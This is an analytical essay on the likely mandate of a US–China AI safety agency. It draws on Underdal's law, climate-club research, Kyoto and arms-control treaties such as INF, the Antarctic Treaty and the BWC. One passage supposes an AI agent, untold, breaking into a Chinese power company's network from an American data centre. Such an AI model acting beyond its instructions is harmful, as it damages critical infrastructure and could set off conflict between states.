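Let *S*ₐ be the set of items that party A accepts and *S*ᵦ the set that party B accepts. The mandate is their overlap, *S*ₐ ∩ *S*ᵦ. It can't contain more items than the shorter list, and it contains as many only if every item on the shorter list is also on the longer one, which is always so when the parties share a single scale. Otherwise the mandate is smaller than either list, and it can be empty even when both parties accept many items.

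An invented example with five items illustrates this. Each number is a party's net gain from having an agreement on an item rather than none. The numbers for A and B are not estimates for the United States and China.

| Item | Gain for A | Gain for B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | 2 | 2 | Passes |
| Exchange of testing methods | 1 | 2 | Passes |
| Inspection | 5 | −2 | B refuses |
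| Access to technology | −2 | 5 | A refuses |
| Limits on development | −4 | 1 | A refuses |
| **Total from the items that pass** | **3** | **4** | |

A would accept three of the items and B would accept four, but they agree on only two. With those two, A gains 3 and B gains 4. If A could write the mandate alone, it would also include inspection and gain 8. If B could write it alone, it would also include technology access and development limits and gain 10.

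Under these rules, whether an item passes depends only on whether each party gains or loses from it, not on how much. A's gain from inspection could be 500 and B would still refuse, because inspection leaves B worse off. Both parties might do better by bundling inspection with access to technology, but the condition that they judge each item on its own merits rules that out.

The result depends on how the negotiators divide up the items. Suppose "inspection" consists of checking how much electricity data centres use, with gains of 2 for A and 1 for B, and examining the models inside them, with 3 for A and −3 for B. These add up to the 5 and −2 in the table. If the parties vote on them separately, the electricity checks pass. A list of five broad subjects could therefore make the overlap look smaller than it would be after a few months of detailed work. This is one reason to be cautious about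 predicting a mandate from what presidents say at summits, where the subjects are always broad.

The example also assumes that the items are independent, so that a party can add up its gains. But an alert from the other side is probably worth more to a government that knows how the other side tests its models, and inspection without an agreed standard might be worth very little.

Finally, it assumes that neither party minds the other's gains, which looks doubtful for AI. "Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump told reporters in September, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Suppose A subtracts 0.6 from its own gain for every unit that B gains. Alerts are worth 2 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.8 to A, so they pass. The exchange of testing methods is worth 1 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.2, so A refuses it even though it would help A in absolute terms. The mandate shrinks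 from two items to one. If A subtracted more than one unit for every unit that B gained, alerts would fail too.

Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, similarly told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe. But both have also talked about AI's value for global competition, she said, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

### The mandate that both might accept

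The table below applies the same method to the two governments' statements up to 21 November 2026. The last column involves some judgement, especially where only one government has taken a clear position.

| Item | United States | China | On both lists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts about incidents | Proposed a channel | Agreed to it | Yes, though nobody has defined an incident |
| Exchange of testing methods | Expects one | Wants technical talks | Probably |
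| Human involvement in major military decisions | Says the leaders agreed on it | Calls for human control of AI in general | Apparently |
| Preventing misuse of AI | Wants to keep powerful models from non-state actors | Wants joint work against misuse and abuse | Yes as an aim, with no powers attached |
| Global rules | Rejects them | Somewhat open to boundaries | No |
| Outside inspection | Rejects international control | No position in the summit statements | Almost certainly not |
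| Limits on development | Opposes a slowdown | Dismissed Amodei's warnings | Very unlikely |
| Chinese access to advanced chips | Tightened its restrictions | Objects to the restrictions | No |

If the United States and China founded an agency on this basis, it would be small, more like a hotline with a technical committee than like the IAEA. Its staff could maintain the alert channel, define what counts as an incident, and bring together the people who test models in each country. They might also record what the two governments have promised about military AI, but they would have no authority to check whether those promises were kept.

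That mandate might still be useful. Bessent said the dialogue was partly meant to prevent a misunderstanding between the two systems, and a timely warning could do that without inspectors. For example, if an AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's network from an American data centre without anyone having told it to attack, Beijing might suspect a deliberate attack. A message from Washington could help if Beijing believed it.

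The promise about military decisions is at the top of the ladder because it would formally be a binding limit, or close to one. But it has little depth if neither government planned to let AI start a major military operation anyway, and without a way to check compliance, it may not even reassure them much.

The form of the promise also seems to matter to Washington. Bessent praised the Shenzhen understanding on Friday 20 November. That same week in Geneva, the United States was among the few countries opposing legally binding rules on autonomous weapons. It was apparently willing to accept human involvement as an understanding between two presidents, but not as a treaty obligation to more than a hundred countries. The two texts differ somewhat in scope, since the Geneva talks cover individual weapons as well as major operations. Still, the most a government will accept on a subject can be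 much less in one legal form than in another.

The two governments may accept the same functions without creating an agency to carry them out. They already have a dialogue and have agreed to a channel, neither of which requires a joint organisation. Kratsios's warning about drift suggests that the US administration might object to a permanent staff even if it accepted each of the staff's tasks.

On the other hand, Washington has no general aversion to joint bodies with China. In May it set up two, which the White House called "institutions". The Board of Trade is limited by design to tariffs on non-sensitive goods and began work within months, and the Board of Investment is a forum for investment questions. But the boards deal with matters such as farm goods and market access. AI is far more sensitive and would be a much harder subject for a joint body.

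### Whether the record confirms the law

The outcomes so far are all consistent with Underdal's law, since no agreement has clearly gone beyond what the less willing government had said it would accept. Trump opposed new guardrails before the September summit, and the summit produced a dialogue and a channel, neither of which restricts anyone's AI. The administration also opposed global governance before Shenzhen, which produced none.

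This is weak confirmation. The British papers on acid rain showed that a government's public position can be well short of its real limit, and no comparable papers are available for the 2026 talks. Trump may have changed his position on guardrails because his limit rose between September and November. He may also have been willing to accept minimum guardrails all along and said otherwise to bargain, or because it was popular with his supporters. Or the guardrails may have no content, in which case he conceded nothing. The law is compatible with all of these explanations, so the episode does little to support it.

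There are also other explanations for a thin agreement, and they would lead one to expect different things later.

One explanation is that the talks are new. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official dialogue. Only two months passed between Bessent's weekend of talks and the meeting in Shenzhen. The European directive on power stations took five years from proposal to agreement, among governments that were allies and met often. Two months may have been too short for Washington and Beijing to learn what the other would accept, let alone write it down. If this is the explanation, the next few meetings should add details such as a definition of an incident, a list of contacts and a first exchange of tests, even if neither government becomes more willing.

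Experienced negotiators may also deliberately start with a narrow agreement. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren examine earlier arrangements, such as the two countries' consultations on military safety at sea. They find that Washington and Beijing can sustain a dialogue when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get some practical or strategic value from it. Officials who know this history might propose only a channel and a dialogue even if their governments would have accepted more. The law predicts the same outcome, but for a different reason.

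At the September summit, the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Wang Zichen, of a think tank in Beijing, told the AP that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability between the two countries more durable. If the summit's general approach was to build channels of communication, the modest result on AI may reflect the state of the relationship more than the limit of what either government would accept on AI.

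Both governments might also prefer vague wording even if they agreed on the substance. An undefined "incident" lets each government decide case by case whether to report one, and undefined "guardrails" let Trump speak of an agreement without telling American companies to change anything. But wording can also be vague because the least willing party would accept nothing more specific. In the Geneva weapons talks, the majority kept replacing specific words with looser ones until the last objector stopped objecting. Without drafts from the US–China talks, we cannot tell whether one side struck out a definition or nobody proposed one.

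The difficulty of verifying what happens inside another country's laboratories could also keep an agreement weak, whatever the two governments want.

Trade also took up much of the leaders' attention. The White House's account of the Beijing summit lists many trade commitments, including 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases. The September summit dealt with tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods and an extension of the trade truce. With so much else on the agenda, officials may have agreed only on what they could settle quickly on AI. This explanation fits May and September better than November. After Shenzhen, Bessent named the understanding on military AI as one of the trip's major achievements and highlighted nothing specific on trade.

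Trade may also have influenced the AI talks more directly, if either government saved concessions on AI for later bargaining or avoided the subject to protect a deal on tariffs. In that case they would not have judged the AI proposals on their merits, and the outcome would not be a fair test of the law. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with the tariff cuts and the future of the truce still to settle. If they settle both and the agreement on AI stays as limited as it was in Shenzhen, it will be harder to attribute its limits to trade.

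## Founding the agency without the least willing government

If the United States and China will agree to little more than alerts and technical exchanges, governments that want more could leave one or both of them out. The law limits an agreement to what its pivotal parties will accept, and a party is pivotal only if the agreement would not be worth having without it. A smaller group could start with inspections or binding standards and admit the reluctant powers later, on terms it had already set.

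### The case for a small group

In a 2006 article on what Underdal's work implied for climate change, Victor blamed the poor results of the UN talks largely on the attempt to bring every country into one binding agreement. He has since credited Underdal with teaching him the merits of letting small groups work on a problem.

Victor's 2011 book *Global Warming Gridlock* turned this into a plan, which *The Club Approach* (Hovi, Sprinz and colleagues, 2017) summarises. A few enthusiastic countries form a club, and each announces what it would do if the others did something in return. They then attract reluctant countries with benefits that only members receive. Underdal co-wrote *The Club Approach*, so he evidently doesn't think his law rules out such a plan.

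George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom had made a more formal case in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that a large organisation tends to be deeper if it starts with a few willing states and admits the others later than if it starts with everyone.

Gilligan's *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) illustrates their reasoning with eleven countries that pollute the same water, numbered from the one that wants the least pollution to the one that wants the most. All members must adopt the same limit, and they choose it by majority vote, so they adopt the limit that the middle country prefers. If all eleven found the organisation, that is country 6, but if only the first five do, it is country 3, which prefers a stricter limit.

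What happens to that limit as the others join depends on how hard it is to change. Suppose that country 1 prefers a limit of 1 unit, country 2 a limit of 2 units, and so on, and that changing the limit after the founding takes two thirds of the votes. Admission could then go like this:

1. Countries 1 to 5 found the organisation and set the limit at 3 units.
2. Country 6 joins because it wants the other benefits of membership, though it would prefer a limit of 6. Three of the six members now want a looser limit, but they need four votes.
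3. Countries 7 and 8 join. Five of the eight members want a looser limit, and they need six.
4. Country 9 joins. Six of the nine members want a looser limit, which is enough. But they need country 4's vote, and country 4 likes 5 units no better than 3, so the new limit has to stay below 5.
5. Countries 10 and 11 join. Seven members want to loosen the limit again, and they need eight.

All eleven countries end up with a limit below 5 units. If they had founded the organisation together, they would have started with a limit of 6, and the five that wanted a stricter one could never have won the eight votes needed to adopt it.

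If decisions had to be unanimous, the founders' limit would be even safer, but each new member could veto anything stricter. An AI agency that admitted China or the United States after setting up inspections could probably keep its inspectors, but it might never gain another power.

The second step is the weak one, because country 6 has to accept a limit it would not have chosen. Downs and his colleagues would wait until reluctant states become more willing. AI changes so fast that waiting could defeat the purpose of the agreement.

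### Outsiders who join on other people's terms

In *Ruling the World*, the political scientist Lloyd Gruber gives another reason why reluctant states join, which he calls "go-it-alone power". Some governments would benefit from an arrangement even if the others stayed out, so a refusal doesn't stop them. Going ahead also changes the situation of those who refused.

Suppose state C gets 0 if nobody cooperates. If A and B reach an agreement without C, it loses 5, perhaps because investors move to A and B. If C joins them, it loses only 2. C would have vetoed the agreement if it could, but once A and B have gone ahead, it prefers to join. In Underdal's terms, C's no-agreement outcome has fallen from 0 to −5, so C will accept agreements it would have rejected before.

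Gruber's main examples are European monetary union and the North American Free Trade Agreement. His *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon* suggests that many developing countries embraced free trade because they feared being left behind while their neighbours went ahead, not because they expected to be better off than before.

Founding the agency without the least willing government works only if that government is worse off outside it. Trade agreements can put outsiders at a disadvantage because members can deny them the same access to their markets. Safety rules tend to benefit outsiders instead. If the members of an AI agency slowed their companies down, an outsider would face fewer accidents from abroad and weaker competition without giving up anything. The founders would need some other benefit that they could withhold.

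States may also respond to a powerful group by building up a rival to it, which scholars of international relations call balancing. Rosecrance's *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?* credits Gruber with new insights into why states join institutions when one might expect them to balance, but disagrees with his explanation of why balancing has declined. Mexico could hardly have balanced against a North American market that included the United States, but China and the United States are each strong enough to lead an AI organisation of their own.

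### Kyoto without the United States

The Kyoto Protocol shows that a group of countries can be large enough to bring an agreement into force but too small for it to succeed. Under Article 25, the protocol could take effect only after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries that together produced at least 55% of the industrialised world's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

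The United States produced about 36% of those emissions. According to *The effectiveness of climate clubs under Donald Trump* (Sprinz, Sælen and colleagues, 2017), the Senate had opposed joining any protocol that set targets for developed countries without substantive obligations for emerging economies. The Clinton administration signed Kyoto anyway but never submitted it to the Senate.

The other industrialised countries still had about 64% of the emissions, enough to pass the threshold, but Russia alone had about 17%, and they would have fallen short without it. The American refusal therefore gave Russia a veto over whether the protocol would take effect. Russia ratified it in late 2004, and it entered into force in February 2005. A group that leaves out one pivotal party may give another party a veto.

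Kyoto could start without the United States, but it covered too little. Hovi and colleagues report that only 36 countries completed the first period, from 2008 to 2012, with binding commitments, and that these countries produced less than 20% of global emissions. Even fewer took on binding commitments for the second period, and Canada withdrew. The United States lost little by staying out, so it did not have the kind of reason to join later that Gruber describes.

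### Do more members make an agreement weaker?

Downs and his colleagues assume that all members have the same obligation. Gilligan shows that if each state can have a different one, there may be no trade-off between breadth and depth. In a pollution treaty, a reluctant state wants to keep its own pollution high but does not want the others to pollute more. The willing states can therefore let it in with an easy target and keep strict targets for themselves.

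In his example, four of five states each emit 1 unit without a treaty, and the fifth, the reluctant one, emits 2. One of the four proposes a treaty that every invited state must accept.

| Emissions | No treaty | Treaty among the four | Treaty among all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that proposes the treaty | 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Each of the other three willing states | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Reluctant state | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
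| **Total** | **6** | **3.47** | **2.18** |

Including the reluctant state makes the three other willing states cut further, from 0.33 to 0.11. They gain so much from the reluctant state's cut that the proposer can ask more of them and still get their consent.

However, the reluctant state would be better off outside the treaty, where it could benefit from the others' cuts without making any. It signs because the model assumes that if any invited state refuses, no treaty takes effect and the talks continue. Gilligan acknowledges this limitation, since most treaties can take effect without everyone. The model rules out what the United States did with Kyoto, which was to stay out while other states went ahead.

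Gilligan accepts that the trade-off is real where members must share one policy, as they do in a currency union. An AI agency would need a shared policy on some matters but not on others. France could admit inspectors even if the United States refused them, much as Britain's neighbours accepted stricter limits on acid rain than Britain did. But the United States and China would probably each refuse a stricter limit on training runs than the other accepted. Separate obligations could help an agency include many other countries, but they might not do much about the difference between these two.

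The economist Scott Barrett gives a different reason for including everyone. In *Consensus Treaties* (2002), he argued that a broad but shallow treaty can do more good than a narrow but deep one. If three countries each cut their emissions by 10 units, the total cut is 30, but if ten countries each cut 4 units, it is 40. The broader treaty may also be cheaper, because the first cuts are usually the cheapest. If a country's costs rise with the square of its cut, the three countries pay 3 × 10² = 300 and the ten pay 10 × 4² = 160. A more recent theoretical paper, *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation*, also finds that broad and shallow agreements leave countries better off than narrow and deep ones, although they don't last as long.

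Barrett's argument is weaker for AI if small steps add up to less than they do for climate. Slight emissions cuts by ten countries make a measurable difference to the climate, but asking companies to be slightly more careful may do little about the danger from a single AI system, even if ten governments do it. Small steps probably do add up for incident alerts, since each additional country that reports accidents gives the others more to learn from.

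#### Evidence from environmental and trade agreements

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, looked for the trade-off in 211 global environmental treaties and protocols. They recorded each one's features and how many countries had ratified it by 2006, and controlled for its subject and how long it had been open. The table gives the difference in ratifications associated with each feature.

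| Feature | Difference in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific targets | −30% |
| Monitoring | +6% (not statistically significant) |
| Enforcement | +6% (not statistically significant) |
| Procedure for settling disputes | +29% |
| Assistance for all members | +79% |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% |
| Its own secretariat | −34% |
| Use of an existing secretariat | −16% (not statistically significant) |

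Specific targets seem to deter countries from joining treaties, but monitoring does not. If AI were similar, an agency would lose more potential members by setting limits than by sending inspectors, contrary to the order the ladder of powers suggests. But Bernauer and colleagues point out that the monitoring in these treaties may be too weak to worry anyone. They recorded only whether a treaty provided for monitoring, so a required annual report could count the same as an inspection.

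Treaties with their own permanent secretariat attracted about a third fewer ratifications, which is awkward for anyone who wants to found an agency. Bernauer and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that treaties that set up new secretariats may also be more ambitious, in which case the secretariats are not what deters countries.

The study also covers only treaties that governments concluded. If a reluctant state weakened the text during negotiations, or the talks collapsed, the ratification counts do not capture the damage. The study also gives every country equal weight. Kyoto appears in the data with 109 ratifications, well above the 64 that the statistical model predicts, although the United States, the world's largest economy, had not ratified it. For a joint AI agency, ratification by the United States and China would matter more than ratification by the next hundred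 countries.

Trade agreements give mixed evidence. Gilligan notes that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) began in 1947 with 23 members, some of them very protectionist, and that its founders did not exclude any country out of fear that it would weaken the agreement. Bearce and Eldredge, in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, find that GATT and its successor, the World Trade Organization, did less to promote trade among their members as they grew. In a poster on the same research, Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge attribute this to decision-making by consensus. A trade-off that was absent at the founding may therefore have appeared later, as more governments acquired a veto.

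Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that the trade-off affects a group's first agreement but not later ones. They attribute the trade-off to members of large groups differing more in what they want. That explanation would apply to Washington and Beijing even though their agency would have only two members.

### Simulated climate clubs

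Kyoto offered outsiders few reasons to join. Hovi and colleagues used a computer simulation of 140 countries and the European Union to see what a better-designed club might achieve. Each member must spend at least 1% of its GDP on cutting emissions. In the main version of the model, the damage avoided would be worth three times the cost if everyone joined.

The founders are enthusiasts who join without waiting for others, but even they leave if they end up worse off than they would be with no club. Every other country joins only if joining makes it better off. The club can attract these countries by offering better access to members' markets, which becomes more valuable as the club grows, so one country's entry can persuade another to follow. It can also use conditional commitments, in which members promise to cut their emissions further if a particular country joins.

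The table shows the percentage of global emissions that the club ends up covering. The small trade benefit is worth about 0.3% of GDP to each member of a US–EU club, and the larger one is worth twice that.

| Founders | No incentives | Commitments only | Small trade benefit only | Small trade benefit and commitments | Larger trade benefit and commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 76 |
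| United States | 0 | 0 | 41 | 47 | 77 |
| EU | 0 | 0 | 36 | 50 | 79 |
| United States and EU | 0 | 50 | 50 | 56 | 79 |
| China, United States and EU | 50 | 50 | 50 | 56 | 79 |
| The 30 most vulnerable countries | 0 | 30 | 30 | 44 | 80 |

Without incentives, a club survives only if its founders include all three of the largest emitters or are a group of large emerging economies (not shown here), and nobody else joins the second kind. With a small trade benefit, the United States or the EU can start a club alone and China will join it. Thirty small countries can also start one, but only because China finds it worthwhile to join them.

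Sprinz and colleagues used the same model to ask what happens if the United States refuses to join any club. Its refusal reduces coverage by only 5 percentage points on average, compared with a case where it joins whenever it would gain, partly because in many cases it would not have joined anyway. Sometimes Indonesia stays out as well, and in rare cases so many other countries do that coverage falls by up to about 60 points. Clubs without the United States can survive, but they rarely cover more than half of global emissions.

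These results are probably too optimistic even for climate change, and Hovi and colleagues present them as showing what clubs could do under relatively favourable conditions. In the model, members always keep their promises, and factories don't move to countries outside the club. When the researchers added past military disputes, deals between the large emitters suffered, mainly because of China's disputes with the United States and India.

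The model also assumes that a club covering half of emissions produces half the benefits. That is reasonable for carbon dioxide, since a tonne does the same damage wherever it comes from. An AI agency that covered half the world's advanced systems might not remove half the danger, because one badly controlled system outside it could harm everyone.

### Is either power dispensable for AI?

Chinese models are close behind American ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. Kimi is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers.

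A three-month lead over China leaves little room for an agreement that slows its members down. Suppose that an agency without China made its members' companies wait six months before releasing a stronger model. If Chinese laboratories kept up their pace, they would catch up after three months and lead for the next three. American companies and their government would know this beforehand. This gives only a rough idea of how strict a limit on development could be without China, since it compares only public models and Chinese progress may depend partly on learning from American work.

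The gap in computing capacity is much larger. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If the next generation of models needs far more computing power, Chinese laboratories may not keep up, and members of an agency without China could delay for longer without losing their lead. But Epoch AI compared only two sites, and a country can spread its work over many smaller data centres.

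Computing capacity matters most for who will build the strongest future systems, but the three-month gap matters more for misuse of existing systems, where China looks pivotal. Once a Chinese company has published a model's weights, an agency cannot recall them, and a criminal in a member state can use the model as easily as anyone else. Bessent's stated aim of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors is therefore hard to achieve without Beijing.

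The United States is even harder to do without. The companies behind the strongest public models are American, and so is the largest data centre. An agency founded without the American government could still work with those companies, but only while they were willing and the government did not tell them to stop.

Whether a power is pivotal also depends on the mandate. A group of governments could usefully exchange testing methods without either the United States or China. Such a group would also benefit from alerts, but it could not prevent a misunderstanding between Washington and Beijing unless both belonged to it. Inspectors limited to European data centres would gain experience but see few of the most advanced systems. Limits on development would need both powers, except perhaps for a delay shorter than the American lead. A smaller group can therefore do without the reluctant powers mainly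 under modest mandates, where it has the least need to exclude them.

### Groups that already leave one or both out

If reluctant powers keep AI agreements shallow, agreements without them should be deeper. Governments had made or proposed at least three such arrangements by the end of 2026.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is the best test of going ahead without the least willing government, because neither the American nor the Chinese government signed it. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed on 9 November. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

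This goes barely beyond what the two absent governments, the United States and China, have accepted between themselves. They had already agreed in September to open a channel for incidents. Outside testing goes further, but "where appropriate" seems to let each signatory decide when it applies.

The result does not refute the case for small groups, because the signatories may not have been the enthusiasts Victor had in mind. Companies signed as well as governments, and a company that fears for its products can be the least enthusiastic party. Google and Meta stayed out, so a company that accepted strict testing would have had to compete with rivals not bound by it. Governments in the group may also have worried about competing with the United States and China. In that case, the two countries limited how strict the agreement could be even though they had no vote on it.

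The United States has also formed a group without China. In November it agreed with eight partners to identify and safeguard AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*, which cites the Financial Times. "Safeguard" could mean anything from a shared list of weak points to common export controls, so the accord could be shallow or deep. But the partners left China out because they want protection from it, not because they wanted a stricter version of something it had been asked to join, and it is hard to see how the group could later admit it. Even a deep accord of this kind would not be a first step towards a joint agency, and it might make one harder to found.

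Li Qiang, the Chinese premier, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2025 and offered to share China's experience and technology with other countries, particularly developing ones. The organisation had no members or charter at that point, so the proposal is not evidence that an organisation without the United States would be deep. It was also quite unlike a club of enthusiasts. Offering technology to developing countries is a good way to attract many members, as the figures on assistance in environmental treaties suggest, but it does not require those members to restrain their own AI development.

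The Chinese proposal and the American accord look more like the balancing that Rosecrance had in mind than the first stage of sequential admission. Either could become the joint agency only if one power joined an organisation whose rules its rival had written. By Gruber's reasoning, it would do so only if staying out had become worse than joining. Washington already denies China its most advanced chips, so threatening to withhold them would add no pressure, and it has shown no willingness to offer them in return for membership.

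## Agreements on few subjects with strong obligations

An agency that limits AI development probably needs both the United States and China as members. Their agreement can still cover only a few subjects. Governments that disagree about most things may both want a great deal of cooperation on a single subject.

This is consistent with Underdal's law, because a government can have a different limit on each subject. Suppose two governments have the following limits on three subjects, on a scale of strictness from 0 to 10.

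| Subject | Limit of A | Limit of B | Strictest rule both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

A treaty that treated all three subjects equally strictly could have a strictness of at most 1. A treaty on subject 1 alone could reach 7. B's limit still decides the outcome, because B is the less enthusiastic party on that subject, but the limit is high. This also counts against giving an agency's staff the same powers over every AI subject, since the most sensitive subject would then limit those powers on all of them.

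### The treaty on intermediate-range missiles

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. Article I (Reagan Library, 1987) obliges each to eliminate its intermediate-range and shorter-range missiles, which meant all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* puts the total at 2,692, of which 846 were American and 1,846 Soviet. Both governments kept their long-range missiles and those launched from ships and aircraft.

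The talks had begun in 1980 and made little progress for years. On 28 February 1987, the Soviet Union announced that it was ready for an agreement on these missiles without waiting to settle other arms disputes. The two governments signed one less than ten months later.

The treaty gave each side five kinds of inspection:

- At the start, inspectors counted the missiles and launchers at the sites that the other side had declared.
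- They watched the other side destroy its missiles.
- When a base closed, they checked that missile work there had stopped.
- They could visit declared sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five. Once they had named a site, their hosts had nine hours to take them there.
- They could watch the gate of one missile plant in each country around the clock.

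The inspectors worked for the two governments, and no international agency took part. In May 1991, when the Soviet Union eliminated the last of its 654 SS-20 missiles, an American and a Soviet team leader signed a report. The signing is shown on the cover of Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, a history of the American inspection agency.

This was much less access than the United States had first asked for. According to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019), the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections in the early 1980s. The Soviet Union refused because inspectors could have learned about missiles the treaty would not ban. American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept their own proposal either, since Soviet inspectors would have had the same access to American stealth technology and radar.

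From 1986 the Americans looked for something narrower and settled on one production plant, with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted missiles made there. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but the Americans thought the arrangement was good enough. Soviet leaders decided that their armed forces had opposed inspections more to cover up waste and incompetence than to protect military power.

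The inspections ended on 31 May 2001, according to a US State Department fact sheet (2001), and after that each side relied on its own intelligence. The United States later accused Russia of testing and deploying a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. Neither side had the right to inspect by then, though the old rules covered only declared sites and might not have settled the dispute. American officials also complained that the treaty left China free to build such missiles. The United States withdrew in August 2019.

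### The Antarctic Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union were also among the twelve countries that signed the Antarctic Treaty on 1 December 1959. It entered into force in 1961 and had 56 parties by 2023, according to the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2023). The treaty bans military bases, weapons tests, nuclear explosions and new territorial claims in Antarctica. The Consultative Parties, which are the original signatories and countries that do substantial research in the region, make decisions by consensus. Amending the treaty requires their unanimous agreement.

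Article VII of *The Antarctic Treaty* lets each Consultative Party appoint its own nationals as observers, with access to all stations, installations and equipment at all times. Consultative Parties may also observe any part of the continent from the air. Every party must give advance notice of its expeditions and of any military personnel or equipment it intends to bring.

The two superpowers therefore accepted in Antarctica roughly the "anytime, anywhere" inspections that neither would accept at home. These inspections posed little risk, because a visit to a polar research station reveals very little about a country's ability to fight a war. But it is hard to say how deep the treaty is, because neither government had to close a missile base in Antarctica. The treaty's main effect was to prevent a competition that might have started later. Consensus has probably helped to preserve the ban.

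### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972, covers a single subject and bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons outright. It has no inspectors. Under Article V, the parties promise to consult each other about problems. Article VI lets a country that suspects a violation ask the UN Security Council to investigate, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. As a permanent member of the Council, the Soviet Union could have vetoed an investigation of itself.

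The Soviet Union had good reason to want that protection, because it ran a large secret weapons programme in violation of the convention. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969. The ban therefore changed the two superpowers' behaviour far less than its ambitious text suggests.

Governments later tried to add a verification system to the convention. According to Wikipedia's *Biological Weapons Convention*, a draft protocol would have created an international organisation to visit declared facilities regularly and investigate suspicious ones. By early 2001 the negotiators still disagreed about much of the draft, including the scope of the visits. The United States rejected it that July, arguing that inspections would endanger security and business secrets without doing much to catch violators.

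### What depth between rivals depends on

Both sides must gain from the agreement, and by enough to outweigh what either could gain by cheating. Coe and Vaynman give a formula for when a deal can survive without inspections. If we leave out the discounting of future gains, the condition is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

S is the total gain from a deal, all of which the other side could offer as a reward for compliance. G is how much better off a cheat would be with the weapon than if the deal collapsed. λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, k is its cost, and τ is the chance that the other side detects it before it succeeds. The left side is therefore the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain.

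With invented values of S = 10, G = 40, λ = 0.2 and k = 1, the right side is 7 and the left side is 2 + 8τ, so the deal needs a detection rate of at least 62.5%. If satellites and spies would catch only 30% of attempts, the deal fails even though both governments would be better off with it. Inspectors might raise the rate to 80%, which would be enough if the inspectors did not learn too much else.

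But if G is 100, the right side rises to 19 while the left side cannot exceed 10, so cheating is the better choice even when detection is certain. AI might be like this. An essay in War on the Rocks warns that some arms control depends on both sides accepting parity, and that an AI race that could end in a lasting monopoly may offer no comparable basis for restraint.

Inspectors also need an object they can recognise and count without learning much else. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) tested a version of this idea on 24 military technologies, asking how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian uses and how widely the armed forces and the economy use each technology. Wide use makes inspection riskier because inspectors see more that has nothing to do with the agreement.

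| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Few obstacles, as with long-range missiles from the 1970s | Agreements possible if inspections are restricted, as with the INF missiles, or unnecessary, as with battleships |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Agreements possible with intrusive inspections, as with nuclear material | Almost no agreements, as with cyber weapons and drones |

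The paper identifies the Biological Weapons Convention as the only agreement that covers few subjects and imposes strong obligations, but describes it as flawed because nobody can properly verify compliance. A laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons, and biotechnology is spread across the economy. The paper predicts that an agreement on AI will also cover few subjects and impose strong obligations.

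Rivals also insist on reciprocity, though not on equal sacrifices. The Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States, but both ended up with none, and each had the same right to inspect the other. Reciprocity can make a government less ambitious, as it did when the Americans considered having Soviet inspectors in their own factories.

### Serious-incident alerts

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states could govern what others do with AI instead of limiting the technology itself. States could then look for the effects of an action without examining the system behind it, but they could respond only after the damage was done. An agreement on serious incidents would work this way.

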